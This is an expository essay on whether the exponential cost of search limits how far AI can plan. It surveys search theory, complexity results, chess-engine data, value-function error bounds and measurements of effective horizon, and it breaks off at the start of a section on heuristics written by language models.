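# Do exponential search costs limit how far AI can plan?

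## Planning as search, and what planning depth measures

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions to reach a goal. Computer scientists have usually treated it as a form of search. A program works out where each available action would lead, then where each action after that would lead, and continues until it reaches the goal. Each further step multiplies the possibilities, so the computation needed for an exhaustive search grows exponentially with the number of steps. Some writers infer that no AI, however fast its hardware, will plan far into the future. Whether they are right depends partly on what "far" means, and people use "planning depth" for several different quantities.

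### The vocabulary of search

The 8-puzzle is a simple example of planning as search. Eight numbered tiles sit in a three-by-three frame with one empty square, and the player slides neighbouring tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. *Solving Problems by Searching*, a chapter of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, uses it as a standard test problem. A *state* is one arrangement of the tiles, an *action* is one slide, and the *goal* is the ordered arrangement. A *plan* is any sequence of slides that leads from the starting state to the goal. Poole and Mackworth explain in *State Spaces* that this model assumes the planner always knows which state it is in, knows exactly what each action will do, and can recognise the goal. The 8-puzzle meets these conditions perfectly, but most projects outside puzzles meet them only roughly.

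The *branching factor*, b, is the average number of actions available at each step. The 8-puzzle allows four slides when the gap is in the centre, three when it is on an edge and two when it is in a corner, so b is a little under 3. The *depth*, d, of a state is the number of steps needed to reach it from the starting state. In a randomly shuffled 8-puzzle, the goal is about 22 slides deep. A *node expansion* is the unit of search work in which the program takes one state and lists its successors, which here are all the arrangements one slide away.

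A program given only the rules has to expand states in some fixed order. A *heuristic* is any quick-to-compute estimate that the program can use to decide where to look or when to stop. In a sliding-tile puzzle, one heuristic is the number of tiles out of place, and a better one is the total number of squares the tiles must move to reach their goal positions. On puzzles with ten-slide solutions, Russell and Norvig report that an uninformed search generated 47,127 nodes on average, while a search using the second heuristic generated 39.

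Two kinds of estimate are especially important below. A *value function* estimates how good a state is, or how far it is from the goal. The sum of travel distances is a hand-written value function, but a program can also learn one from solved examples. It might learn that states with five misplaced tiles tend to be about 14 slides from the goal. A *policy* gives each available action a probability. When the gap is in a corner, for example, a policy might give one slide a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1. A player with a perfect policy could choose every move without looking ahead.

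Good estimates also take computation, but it can be done in advance. Sliding the tiles of an 8-puzzle can produce 181,440 arrangements. A program could search backwards from the goal through all of them once and store each one's distance from the goal. It could then solve any of these puzzles by comparing a few stored distances before each slide, which takes about sixty lookups per puzzle. Neural networks also split their computation between preparation and use. *Training compute* is the computation used to adjust a network before anyone uses it, and *inference-time compute* is the computation used on each problem after training. Regulators have mostly counted training compute. For example, GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* notes that the EU AI Act places additional requirements on general-purpose systems above a training threshold of 10^25 floating point operations.

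### What exhaustive lookahead costs

Starting from a single state, a program that considers every possible action at each step generates b states one step ahead, b² two steps ahead and b^d at depth d. The total is b + b² + … + b^d. The last term makes up most of this total (97% when b is 35, a little over half when b is 2), so the total is usually shortened to b^d.

A typical chess position offers about 35 legal moves, counting each player's turn as one step. The table compares chess with a problem that offers two choices at each step. It uses a search speed of one million nodes per second, a round figure from Russell and Norvig.

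| Depth | States at that depth, b = 2 | Time | States at that depth, b = 35 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 0.03 milliseconds | 53 million | 53 seconds |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 millisecond | 2.8 × 10^15 | 87 years |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1 second | 7.6 × 10^30 | 2.4 × 10^17 years |

Faster machines extend lookahead only a little. A thousandfold speed-up adds ten steps when the branching factor is 2, and fewer than two when it is 35. Memory can run out even sooner than time. With a branching factor of 10 and 1,000 bytes per node, a search that keeps every state it has generated takes 13 days to reach depth 12, which may be tolerable, but it also needs a petabyte of storage, more than any personal computer has.

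The formula counts paths, but many paths can lead to the same state. In the 8-puzzle, a tile can slide out and straight back, and different orders of sliding often produce the same arrangement. A tree of depth 22 with three branches at each step contains about 31 billion nodes, but the puzzle has only 181,440 reachable arrangements. A program that records the arrangements it has visited expands each one at most once, which cuts the work by a factor of about 170,000.

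This is enough for the 8-puzzle because the puzzle is tiny. *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (Adams, Cassim and colleagues, 2026) puts its hardest positions 31 slides from the solution. For the 15-puzzle, the same game on a four-by-four board, the paper gives a maximum of 80 slides and about 10^13 arrangements. Adding one row and one column multiplies the number of states by more than fifty million.

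### Three quantities under one name

Planning depth has no unique definition, as Eluchans, Lancia and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, but people generally use it to mean how far beyond the present state someone is thinking. For machines, a workable definition is the number of steps ahead whose consequences a system takes into account, whether it searches through them or has learned to judge them. This is hard to observe directly, so writers who put a number on planning depth tend to report something easier to measure: *search depth* (the steps a program explicitly works through), *plan length* (the steps in the plan it produces) or *duration* (the calendar or working time a project spans).

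Search depth has a clear meaning when the search is exhaustive, but few practical searches are. Chess engines report a nominal depth, but Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, warn that an engine at nominal depth D has not considered every variation of that length, because it follows promising lines further and drops others early. Models of human players also search selectively. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* includes a model of an expert at four-in-a-row on a board of 36 squares, which reaches a depth of about five with 636 rounds of expansion. An exhaustive search to that depth would take roughly 1.5 million rounds. Two searches described as "five moves deep" can therefore differ by a factor of more than two thousand in the number of expansions.

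A long plan may need no search. Someone baking a cake from a recipe carries out thirty steps in order without exploring alternatives. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle is a more extreme example that a computer can check. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg for temporary storage, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2^D − 1 moves, which is 1,048,575 for 20 disks. Yet a simple rule gives every move. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) uses a version of this rule in which the position of the last 1 in the binary move number determines which disk to move, and each disk travels around the pegs in a fixed direction.

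Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a small language model, gpt-4.1-mini, carry out the 20-disk solution. Each call gave the model the current arrangement, the previous move and a written strategy, and the model returned one move. The system sampled several answers for each step and accepted the first to lead every rival by three votes. It completed all the moves without a mistake. Since a player almost always has three legal moves to choose from, b^d for this plan has about half a million digits. Even a search that never visited an arrangement twice would have some 3.5 billion arrangements to consider, while the system made only a few million calls to the model.

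The researchers deliberately supplied the strategy because they wanted to test execution separately from insight. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) also separates the two, using a simpler task in which the model receives the plan as a list of keys and only has to look up their values and keep a running sum. Neither experiment tests whether a model could have discovered the plan. The Hanoi run does show that a plan's length alone creates no need for search if the right next step can be determined directly from the current state.

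Chess has the reverse case, a short plan that is harder to produce than a million-move Hanoi solution because it takes so much search. In Plaskett's Puzzle, an endgame study that Gijs van Breukelen composed in 1970, White can force checkmate in 15 moves. It stumped several grandmasters at a Brussels tournament in 1987 before Mikhail Tal solved it. Maharaj and colleagues gave a corrected version to two of the leading engines of 2021. Stockfish 14 took 24 minutes on an ordinary desktop processor, and reached a nominal depth of 37 half-moves, before it found the mate. Leela Chess Zero, which examines far fewer positions and uses a neural network to choose them, had still not found it after 60 million nodes. The solution includes an early knight sacrifice that looks like a plain loss of material until the whole mating sequence is in view.

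A plan's duration is also separate from its depth. A person who sets up a standing order to pay a thirty-year mortgage has made a plan that spans decades but contains one action. A large amount of work also isn't necessarily one long task. The organisation METR measures AI capabilities by the time a human expert would need for the same task, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

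The length of a plan in hours also doesn't determine how many steps it has. Russell and Norvig imagine a traveller in the Romanian city of Arad who must get to Bucharest. If the available actions were as small as "move the left foot forward an inch", the traveller would probably never find the way out of the car park. If each action is a drive from one town to the next, the trip takes four actions. The distance and the travel time are the same in both descriptions, but d differs by a factor of many thousands, and d is in the exponent. Anyone who applies the formula to a six-month project first has to decide what counts as a step, and the answer will depend heavily on that decision.

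### Any plan, or the best plan

Exhaustive search to depth d, which takes on the order of b^d steps, guarantees that a program either finds the shortest plan or establishes that none of length d or less exists. Much planning doesn't need this guarantee. Helmert (2026), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, a lecture course at the University of Basel, separates state-space search, which may return any solution, from optimal state-space search, which may return only a minimum-cost one. Poole and Mackworth mention an intermediate case, a planner that accepts any solution within 10% of the optimum.

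Finding a shortest solution can take vastly more computation than finding any solution, as sliding puzzles show. *Improvements in Sub-optimal Solving of the (N^2-1)-Puzzle via Joint Relocation of Pebbles* (2016) summarises the known results for a board with n squares to a side. A simple parity check determines whether an arrangement can be solved. If it can, a dedicated method finds a solution in time that grows no faster than n³, so doubling the side of the board multiplies the bound on the work by eight. But deciding whether a solution exists within a given number of slides is NP-complete, and every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. *Playing Games with Algorithms* reports that a fast method can get within a constant multiple of the shortest solution, but that getting within a fixed number of slides of it is already NP-hard.

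A five-by-five sliding-tile puzzle has around 10^25 arrangements, but a person who has learned to solve it row by row will finish in a few minutes and rarely think more than a handful of slides ahead. The resulting plan is long even though the search was shallow, and the person doesn't know whether a shorter solution exists.

In some problems, almost any plan short of the best one fails. When Stockfish finally found the mate in Plaskett's Puzzle, it rated every other leading candidate for the first move as losing for White. Real planning may include problems like this chess study as well as problems like the sliding puzzle, which has many adequate routes and a dependable procedure for finding one. How much of it resembles each is an empirical question that we can't answer from b^d.

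The formula limits search depth, at least for a system that searches exhaustively. Does it also limit plan length and duration? If a system can search every possibility only ten steps ahead, can it still produce a sound plan of a thousand steps, or complete a project that would take people months?

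## The argument that exponential cost limits how far AI can plan

The argument for answering no has four steps:

1. Planning is search. To find a good plan, a system has to work through the actions open to it and what would follow from each.
2. Searching d steps ahead takes about b^d node expansions.
3. The computation available to AI grows at best exponentially over time.
4. So planning depth grows at best linearly over time.

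The worry goes back at least to 1973, when James Lighthill's report on AI research named "combinatorial explosion" as the central failing of the programs of the day. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) restates Lighthill's point as b^d, the number of possible sequences when there are b moves available at each of d steps. With 35 moves at each of 80 steps, chess has about 10^123 possible lines of play. Computers have become much faster since 1973, so the modern argument is about how much deeper the extra speed lets programs search.

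### A fraction of a move each year

Suppose a program can expand C nodes. An exhaustive search with branching factor b reaches depth d when b^d = C, so d = ln C / ln b. If C grows by a factor g every year, the depth grows by ln g / ln b steps a year, however deep the search already was.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computation spent on the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. With chess's branching factor of about 35, that growth would let an exhaustive search reach ln 4 / ln 35, or about 0.4, of a step further each year. They put the growth of "effective compute", which also counts improvements in algorithms, at about tenfold a year. The table shows how much further an exhaustive search would reach after ten years at each rate.

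| Branching factor | Extra steps if computation grows 4× a year | Extra steps if it grows 10× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 33 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 35 | 3.9 | 6.5 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

In chess, a ten-billion-fold increase in compute lets a program search about three more moves ahead for each player. This overestimates the gain, because it assumes that the compute used to choose a single move grows as fast as the compute used for a whole training run.

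The third premise could be false for a while, which would help AI. Genewein and colleagues discuss hyperbolic growth, in which AI speeds up AI research and the growth rate keeps rising. Depth would then grow faster than linearly over time, though still only as the logarithm of the computation. If the first two premises are right, the conclusion is hard to avoid.

### What the hardness theorems prove

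Several theorems limit what any algorithm can do in general, so replacing exhaustive search with a better algorithm may not avoid exponential growth in computation. However, each theorem depends on assumptions that matter a good deal here.

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a simple planning language. A state is a list of conditions that are true or false. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for it to have any effect, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. For example, moving block C from block A to the table requires that C be on A with nothing on top of it. Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe that such problems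 need more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it. Bylander's proof takes any program that runs in this much memory and builds a planning problem whose actions simulate the program's steps, so that a plan exists exactly when the program accepts its input. A planner that was fast on every problem could therefore quickly determine whether any such program accepts its input. The problem stays this hard even if each action has at most two preconditions and two postconditions.

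"Size" in this theorem means the length of the problem's description, not the number of steps in a plan. A problem with n conditions can have 2^n states, and its shortest plan can be exponentially long, as in the Towers of Hanoi. So the theorem doesn't imply that a thousand-step plan is hard to find. It also concerns planners that must succeed on every instance. Bylander accepted heuristics that solve most instances as a valid approach, and cited an earlier result that most instances are easy under certain assumptions about how they arise. Bylander also identified some easy special cases. For example, a program can find a plan in polynomial time if actions have only positive preconditions and each changes a single condition. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks is one such problem, because one can always unstack everything and then build the required towers from the table up.

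*A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes* (Kearns, Mansour and Ng, 2002) presents an algorithm whose running time grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead. A Markov decision process is a model of choice under uncertainty in which each action leads to various next states with fixed probabilities and yields a reward. The planner isn't given these probabilities, but it can submit a state and an action to a simulator, which returns a reward and a randomly drawn next state. The algorithm samples a fixed number of outcomes, C, for each of k actions, does the same from each resulting state, and continues to a horizon of H steps, beyond which discounting makes further rewards negligible. Its running time is on the order of (kC)^H, which doesn't depend on the number of states, even if there are infinitely many.

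Kearns and colleagues then proved that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid needing a number of queries that grows exponentially with the horizon. Their example is a tree in which every state offers two actions and only one randomly chosen leaf, at depth H, holds a reward. Finding that leaf takes on the order of 2^H queries because nothing along the way indicates where it is. H depends on how heavily the planner discounts future rewards. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 10% and the allowed error is a tenth of the maximum reward, H is about 22 and the search takes some four million queries. If the reduction is 1% per step, with the same allowed error, H is about 229 and the search takes around 10^69 queries.

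Few real problems are this uninformative. A chess player can see material gains and exposed kings long before checkmate. But useful clues don't always prevent exponential cost, as Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) showed in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*. In their setting, the planner has a list of numerical features for every state and action, and some fixed weighting of those features is guaranteed to give the exact value of every action, assuming optimal play afterwards. The planner doesn't have the weights, and in the worst case the number of queries it needs still grows exponentially with either the number of features or the horizon, whichever gives fewer queries.

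That construction uses an exponentially large set of actions, with random rewards at the last step. In *TensorPlan and the Few Actions Lower Bound for Planning in MDPs*, Weisz, Szepesvári and György (2021) found that planning can still require exponentially many queries with a much smaller set, one that grows only as the fourth root of the number of features or the square root of the horizon. They also identified cases where polynomially many queries are enough. The TensorPlan algorithm achieves this if the values of states are linear in the features and the number of actions is fixed. However, the number of actions is in the exponent of the polynomial, so the guarantee is of little practical use with 35 actions. If both the transitions and the rewards are deterministic, an earlier method needs polynomially many queries regardless of the number of actions.

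The lower bounds from Kearns and Weisz count queries, so they would hold even if someone proved that all PSPACE problems are easy. But a planner that already had the right weights in Weisz's problem wouldn't need any queries, because it could score the available actions and take the best one. The exponential number of queries is needed to discover the weights from scratch, using a simulator, while facing the decision. The theorem doesn't cover a system that has learned them beforehand.

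### The case for a limit on AI

Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, applies the argument to AI most directly. Guinn says the main purpose of intelligence is to predict the future and make plans, and argues that exponential increases in computing power bring only modest linear improvements in either, so a machine with a billion times a person's computing power might be only marginally better at planning. The argument about prediction rests on chaos, a separate problem that would remain even if search required no computation.

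To test this, Guinn had the chess engine Stockfish play itself, stopped 100 games after 20 moves, and had it choose the best move in each position under different search budgets. Guinn compared these choices with the top three moves from a search of 2^34 positions, which took about four hours. Disagreement fell steeply at first and then levelled off. A search of 2^30 positions was no more likely to select a best move than a search of 2^23, despite covering 128 times as many positions. Beyond about 2^19 positions, each doubling changed the engine's choice only about 5% of the time. The returns do diminish, but this measure doesn't capture how much the disagreements matter, because several moves are about equally good in many middlegame positions.

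Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, provide stronger evidence. They collected the playing strength and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019, during which the computing power used grew by a factor of 10^8. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. In Go, the corresponding gain was 246 points. In weather forecasting, each tenfold increase improved three-day forecasts by about a third of a degree. Equal gains in chess rating took exponentially more computation even though the programs evaluated positions and discarded unpromising moves.

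Whether the relationship is linear depends on the unit, however. A lead of 242 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 80%, or odds of four to one. Another tenfold increase in computing power raises the odds to sixteen to one. The same data give a straight line with strength in rating points and a power law with strength in odds, but neither unit measures planning depth.

Two recent essays argue that better heuristics won't remove the limit. Raye, in *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, argues that a superintelligence may have much better heuristics than ours, but that they leave the complexity class of optimal planning unchanged. Lunt grants that heuristics can shrink a problem enormously. By the essay's figures, chess has at least 10^120 possible games, but only about 10^40 once the obvious blunders are excluded. But Lunt objects that discovering the heuristics itself takes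 a computationally intensive search through an exponential space. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself Go, used 10 to 100 billion times more computation in training than it needs for a game. A new kind of problem would require a similar amount of computation again, and many real problems, such as curing a disease, can't be simulated millions of times as Go can.

The argument is strongest in this form, where guidance works but the cost of acquiring it is exponential. Lunt also claims that language models can only reuse insights that people have already found, and that claim has not held up. Among the results of frontier models, Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, along with hundreds of other mathematical manuscripts. The argument about cost doesn't depend on Lunt's claim about reusing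 insights.

### Gwern's reply

The best-known rebuttal is *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the essayist Gwern. It addresses the broader argument that AI will have only small long-term consequences because most tasks an intelligent agent needs to solve are computationally hard. The essay challenges nearly every step from that premise to the conclusion. Some of its objections show that the theorems don't apply to the problems people care about, while others accept the theorems and dispute what follows from them.

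The strongest objection to the theorems is that they describe worst cases. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, is intractable in general, but Gwern notes that programs have found exact solutions for up to 85,900 cities. A footnote gives an example from planning. Jussi Rintanen's planner translates planning problems into large logical formulas, which it passes to a general solver. On one benchmark with 13,840 actions, it established that no plan fits within 65 time steps and found one that fits within 85. On another, with 989,250 actions, it found a 20-step plan without backtracking. If one in a hundred of those actions were available at each step, b^d would be about 10^80. These benchmarks belong to the family of problems that Bylander proved PSPACE-complete, but the planner can solve them because they have structure that the worst cases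 lack.

Gwern also points out that an approximate answer is often enough. For a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world, programs have found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. Accepting approximate answers gets around theorems about optimal plans, including Raye's point about complexity classes. The sliding puzzles in the previous section also show that finding any plan can be easier than finding the best one. But this doesn't address Bylander's main theorem, which is about finding any plan at all, or the lower bound from Kearns and colleagues, which already allows for a margin of error.

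Sometimes an agent can avoid the hard problem by choosing a different one. A warehouse robot that navigates poorly doesn't need a better planner if someone paints lines or sticks barcodes on the floor. The theorem about the original problem still holds, but nobody has to solve that problem. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* makes a similar case. When a commenter asks whether combinatorial explosion might still be a "soft limit" on intelligence, the post's author replies that designing an engine or a computer processor by trying out designs would also run into an explosion, yet people design both.

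The remaining objections are consistent with the theorems. One is that complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two systems facing the same exponential can differ greatly in speed. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots wouldn't need to solve every hard problem quickly to defeat humanity, only to have better imperfect heuristics than ours. This is a good point about guiding the search. Raw speed is a much weaker reply, at least where the search really is exhaustive, because a millionfold speedup at b = 35 adds only about four steps. Better algorithms can help far more. Thompson and colleagues cite a study which found that a modern chess program running on a single 1994 desktop computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, then world champion. IBM's Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it defeated him.

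Gwern also replies that small advantages can have large effects. Gwern calculates from their ratings that the chess engine Komodo would beat Magnus Carlsen at his peak in about 94% of single games and 99.8% of five-game matches. An investor who does 1% better every year ends up far ahead, and a developer can copy a capable AI onto as many machines as are available. Guinn concedes much of this, estimating that a player who finds a better move just 5% of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60–70% of games. So an AI that plans only slightly further than people could still outcompete them. This matters for judging AI's consequences, but it doesn't show that any AI will plan far ahead.

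Gwern's examples show that hard problems often have easy instances, but they don't show that planning a six-month project is one of them. The solvers in those examples use methods that researchers refined over decades for problems with exact rules, and most projects have nothing comparable. Gwern doesn't claim otherwise, and says that anyone who wants to establish limits on what AI can do would need a much more detailed analysis, linking algorithmic performance to results on actual tasks.

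The first premise, that planning is unguided search, is the one that needs that analysis, because the rest of the argument depends on it. With a million node expansions, an exhaustive search reaches a depth of about 4 if b is 35. If guidance cuts the number of actions worth following up to an average of 2 per step, the same budget reaches depth 20, and at an average of 1.1 it reaches 145. At exactly 1, the number of node expansions is proportional to the length of the plan. Only evidence from real systems can show how close they come to 1, how much work they need beforehand to get there, and whether they stay there on unfamiliar problems.

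## Value functions: stopping the search early

A value function shortens a search by replacing everything beyond a certain depth with an estimate. A chess program that can't search as far as checkmate can look four half-moves ahead and evaluate the positions it reaches. The exponent in b^d then falls from the length of the game to the number of steps the program looks ahead. How much stopping early weakens the program's play depends on how good its estimates are.

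### Looking ahead a fixed number of steps

To look h steps ahead, a program generates every state it can reach in h steps and scores each one with its value function. It then works backwards, giving each earlier state the value of its best successor plus any reward collected on the way. If it is the opponent's turn, the state instead gets the value of the successor that is worst for the program. Once the states one step ahead have values, the program takes the action with the highest value, observes the result and searches again from the new state.

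Choosing each move takes about b^h node expansions, so the total grows only linearly with the number of moves. With b = 35 and h = 4, one player's 40 moves in an 80-step chess game take about 60 million expansions, compared with 10^123 possible lines of play.

In two-player games, *alpha-beta pruning* lets a program skip part of this tree without changing its answer. Suppose the program has found that one move leads at worst to an even position, and then finds that a second move lets the opponent win its queen. It can ignore the opponent's other replies to the second move, because that move is already worse than the first. If the program always examines the best move first, the number of positions it must examine at depth d falls from b^d to about b^(d/2), so the same computation reaches twice as deep. For chess at depth 10, at the search speed assumed earlier, that cuts 87 years to a couple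 of minutes. Growth is still exponential, as if there were about six moves per position instead of 35. Getting close to these savings requires a good guess at the best move.

### What accuracy is worth

Suppose a value function is never wrong by more than ε, and each step of delay multiplies the worth of a reward by a discount γ, which is less than 1. If a program knows exactly what its actions do and looks h steps ahead before each one, it loses at most

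2γ^h ε / (1 − γ)

compared with perfect play. An error h steps away counts for only γ^h ε in the present choice. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, each level of lookahead shrinks the error by a factor of γ. The 2 is there because the program may overrate a bad action and underrate a good one at the same time. Dividing by 1 − γ allows for a similar mistake at every later step, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) states the bound for one step of lookahead, 2γε/(1 − γ). The general form follows by applying it to an estimate that h − 1 further levels of lookahead have already improved.

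A planner can therefore reduce its possible loss by searching deeper or by using a better value function. At γ = 0.9, halving ε lowers the bound as much as 6.6 more steps of lookahead would, because 0.9^6.6 is about one half. If b is 3, those steps would make the search about 1,400 times larger. The table gives the same calculation for other discounts.

| Discount γ | Steps of lookahead that halving ε saves | Saving in search, b = 3 | Saving in search, b = 35 |
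|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 1,400-fold | 1.4 × 10^10-fold |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 2.8 million-fold | 7 × 10^20-fold |
| 0.99 | 69 | 8 × 10^32-fold | 3 × 10^106-fold |

The length of the plan doesn't appear in the bound, but a planner that gives weight to distant results needs a γ close to 1. At such values, searching deeper is not a practical way to make up for an inaccurate value function, and improving the value function works much better. To keep the loss below 1 unit while looking only one step ahead, a planner needs an ε of about 0.056 at γ = 0.9 and 0.005 at γ = 0.99. The planner then gives weight to a future ten times longer, and its value function must be about eleven times more accurate. That may be difficult, but the requirement doesn't grow exponentially. How much training it takes to reach that accuracy is a separate question, which the evidence from board games will help to answer.

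This is a worst-case bound, and typical losses can be far smaller. A program suffers the full loss only if its errors fall in exactly the wrong places at every decision. If a value function overrates every state by the same amount, the program still chooses correctly every time. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program, plays much better with lookahead than its trained network does alone. According to the paper, this is because choosing an action by one-step lookahead amounts to one step of Newton's method, a way of solving equations that usually converges very fast from a good starting point.

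The bound also assumes that the program predicts the effects of its actions perfectly. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends it to a program whose model is slightly wrong. The value function's error still fades with depth, but the model's error does not. If all we know about the values is that rewards are bounded, the model's error adds the same amount to the bound however deep the search goes. Someone who plans a product launch with a mistaken idea of what customers want won't correct it by thinking more steps ahead.

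### When looking further makes decisions worse

The bound gives no assurance in a game where only the result matters. A win after 60 moves is worth as much as a win after 30, so γ is 1 and the bound is infinite. Deeper lookahead can even make decisions worse. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, trace this finding to Beal, Nau and Pearl, who in the early 1980s studied artificial games in which the outcome of each line of play was independent of all the others. Programs that searched deeper in these games chose worse moves. A position in such a game gives little information about its neighbours. Picking the best of many noisy estimates tends to select overestimates, and each further level of search can add more error than information.

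Nau and colleagues concluded in 2010 that the effect is strongest when each position allows many moves, nearby positions have unrelated values and the value function can return only a few scores. Most real games don't fit this description, although the effect appears in some chess endings and in variants of the board game Kalah. The chess programs in the previous section improved steadily with more computing power over six decades, which suggests that the effect is not common in chess.

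Nguyen and Ramanujan investigated whether Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) has the same weakness. MCTS spends more effort on moves that have looked good so far, so its tree grows unevenly, and it scores each move by averaging the results found beneath it. They invented games in which a player with a winning position always has one safe move, and every other move has a fixed probability of being a losing blunder. When that probability is 1, the averages beneath good and bad moves converge as the tree deepens. Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that MCTS can then get worse with depth even with a perfect value function. But with a budget of 1,000 nodes, the theorem requires an exploration parameter above 8,000, while a typical value is around 1. They also observed the effect in experiments on a range of these games.

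Such unforgiving positions occur in chess. Researchers used deep Stockfish searches to judge who was winning, and estimated that in 40–50% of the positions they sampled, over 90% of the alternatives to the best move would change the result.

### A* and the price of a guarantee

A program that needs a complete plan can also use its value function to decide which state to expand next. The standard method, A*, adds the distance traveled to reach a state to the estimated distance from there to the goal, and expands the state with the lowest total. In a sliding-tile puzzle, a state that took six slides to reach and is an estimated ten slides from the goal has a total of 16. A* expands it before a state that took four slides to reach and is an estimated 14 from the goal, for a total of 18.

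A heuristic that never overestimates the remaining path length is *admissible*. The combined distance the tiles have to travel is one example, because each slide moves one tile by one square. With an admissible heuristic, A* always returns a shortest plan. Any shorter plan would run through a state with a lower total, and A* would have expanded that state first.

A* can go straight to the goal if its heuristic is perfect, and it is an uninformed search if the heuristic returns zero everywhere. According to a theorem from the 1970s, if the heuristic is off by at most a constant, the number of expansions grows only in proportion to the length of the plan. But the theorem assumes a fixed branching factor, a single goal state and only one route to each state.

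Helmert and Röger (2007), in *How Good is Almost Perfect?*, studied standard planning problems, where these assumptions fail. They took a heuristic that is always exactly c steps too low (or zero, when the goal is closer than that) and counted the states that A* must expand. In one problem, a robot with two arms carries balls from one room to another. With 16 balls, the shortest plan has 47 steps. If the heuristic is one step too low, A* must expand 5,046,269 states, half of the total. If it is three steps too low, A* must expand nearly all of them and does no better than an uninformed search. In another problem, the top block of a tower must be moved to the bottom. With a heuristic one step too low, A* expands at least 254 states for eight blocks and 2,605,384 for 14.

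This happens because many plans are equally good. The robot can carry the balls in any order, so almost every combination of moved and unmoved balls lies on some shortest plan. A slightly low estimate makes all these states seem like they might lead to an even shorter plan, and A* has to rule each one out.

The exponential cost comes from proving that no shorter plan exists. Planners that accept any plan solved all 20 of the standard ball-carrying tasks in a few milliseconds, while two leading optimal planners solved at most eight. Helmert and Röger consider further refinement of the heuristic basically fruitless beyond a certain point. They recommend instead designing planners to detect that the balls are interchangeable, an approach their lower bound doesn't rule out.

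### How far ahead common tasks require looking

Worst cases and invented games don't show how much lookahead ordinary tasks need. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) measured this for 155 environments that researchers use to test reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The collection, BRIDGE, has 67 Atari games, 55 levels of procedurally generated games and 33 gridworlds. None involves chance, and each lasts 10 to 200 steps. The team listed every state of each environment, up to tens of millions, to calculate the best actions exactly.

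They then tried a very crude value function, which scores an action by the average result of taking it and then moving at random. In 104 of the 155 environments, always taking the action with the best score would result in perfect play, with no further lookahead. PPO, a popular learning algorithm, found a perfect policy in 80 of these 104 environments but in only 15 of the other 51.

The *effective horizon* extends this idea to environments that need some search. It is based on a program that tries every sequence of k actions and follows each with m random playouts. With A actions at each step, the effective horizon H is the smallest value of k + log_A m that lets the program reliably identify the best actions. In a task of T steps, the program needs T²A^H steps of experience, whereas the worst case is about T·A^T/2. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, which has three actions,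 the worst case is about 10^25 steps. H is at most 10.2, so the program needs fewer than 200 million steps, and PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million.

A long task can have a short effective horizon H. If every correct action adds to the final score, H stays small even when the player sees the score only at the end, because random play scores a little higher on average after a good action than after a bad one. But in a problem like Kearns and colleagues' tree with one rewarded leaf, H is about as long as the task.

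Laidlaw and colleagues found that estimates based on H had a correlation of 0.81 with the amount of experience PPO needed, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case formula. The typical H-based estimate was wrong by a factor of 31, and the typical worst-case estimate by a factor of 70 billion. H also predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO would find a perfect policy within five million steps. But computing H requires a complete list of states, which nobody has for a months-long project, and H doesn't account for a program's ability to apply what it learned in one state to similar ones.

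In a follow-up, *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) added randomness by giving each action a 25% chance of being replaced by a repeat of the previous one. In more than half of the environments, the crude value function was still enough to get within 5% of the best possible score. They also built a learning algorithm that relies on only a few steps of lookahead from random play. It succeeded in 85% of the environments where PPO and DQN, another standard algorithm, both succeeded, and in none where both failed.

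### Heuristics written by language models

Planning researchers used to spend years developing a good heuristic, but language models can now write one in minutes. A bad heuristic may slow a planner down, but it can't make the planner return an invalid plan, whereas a language model that writes the plan itself may return an invalid one.

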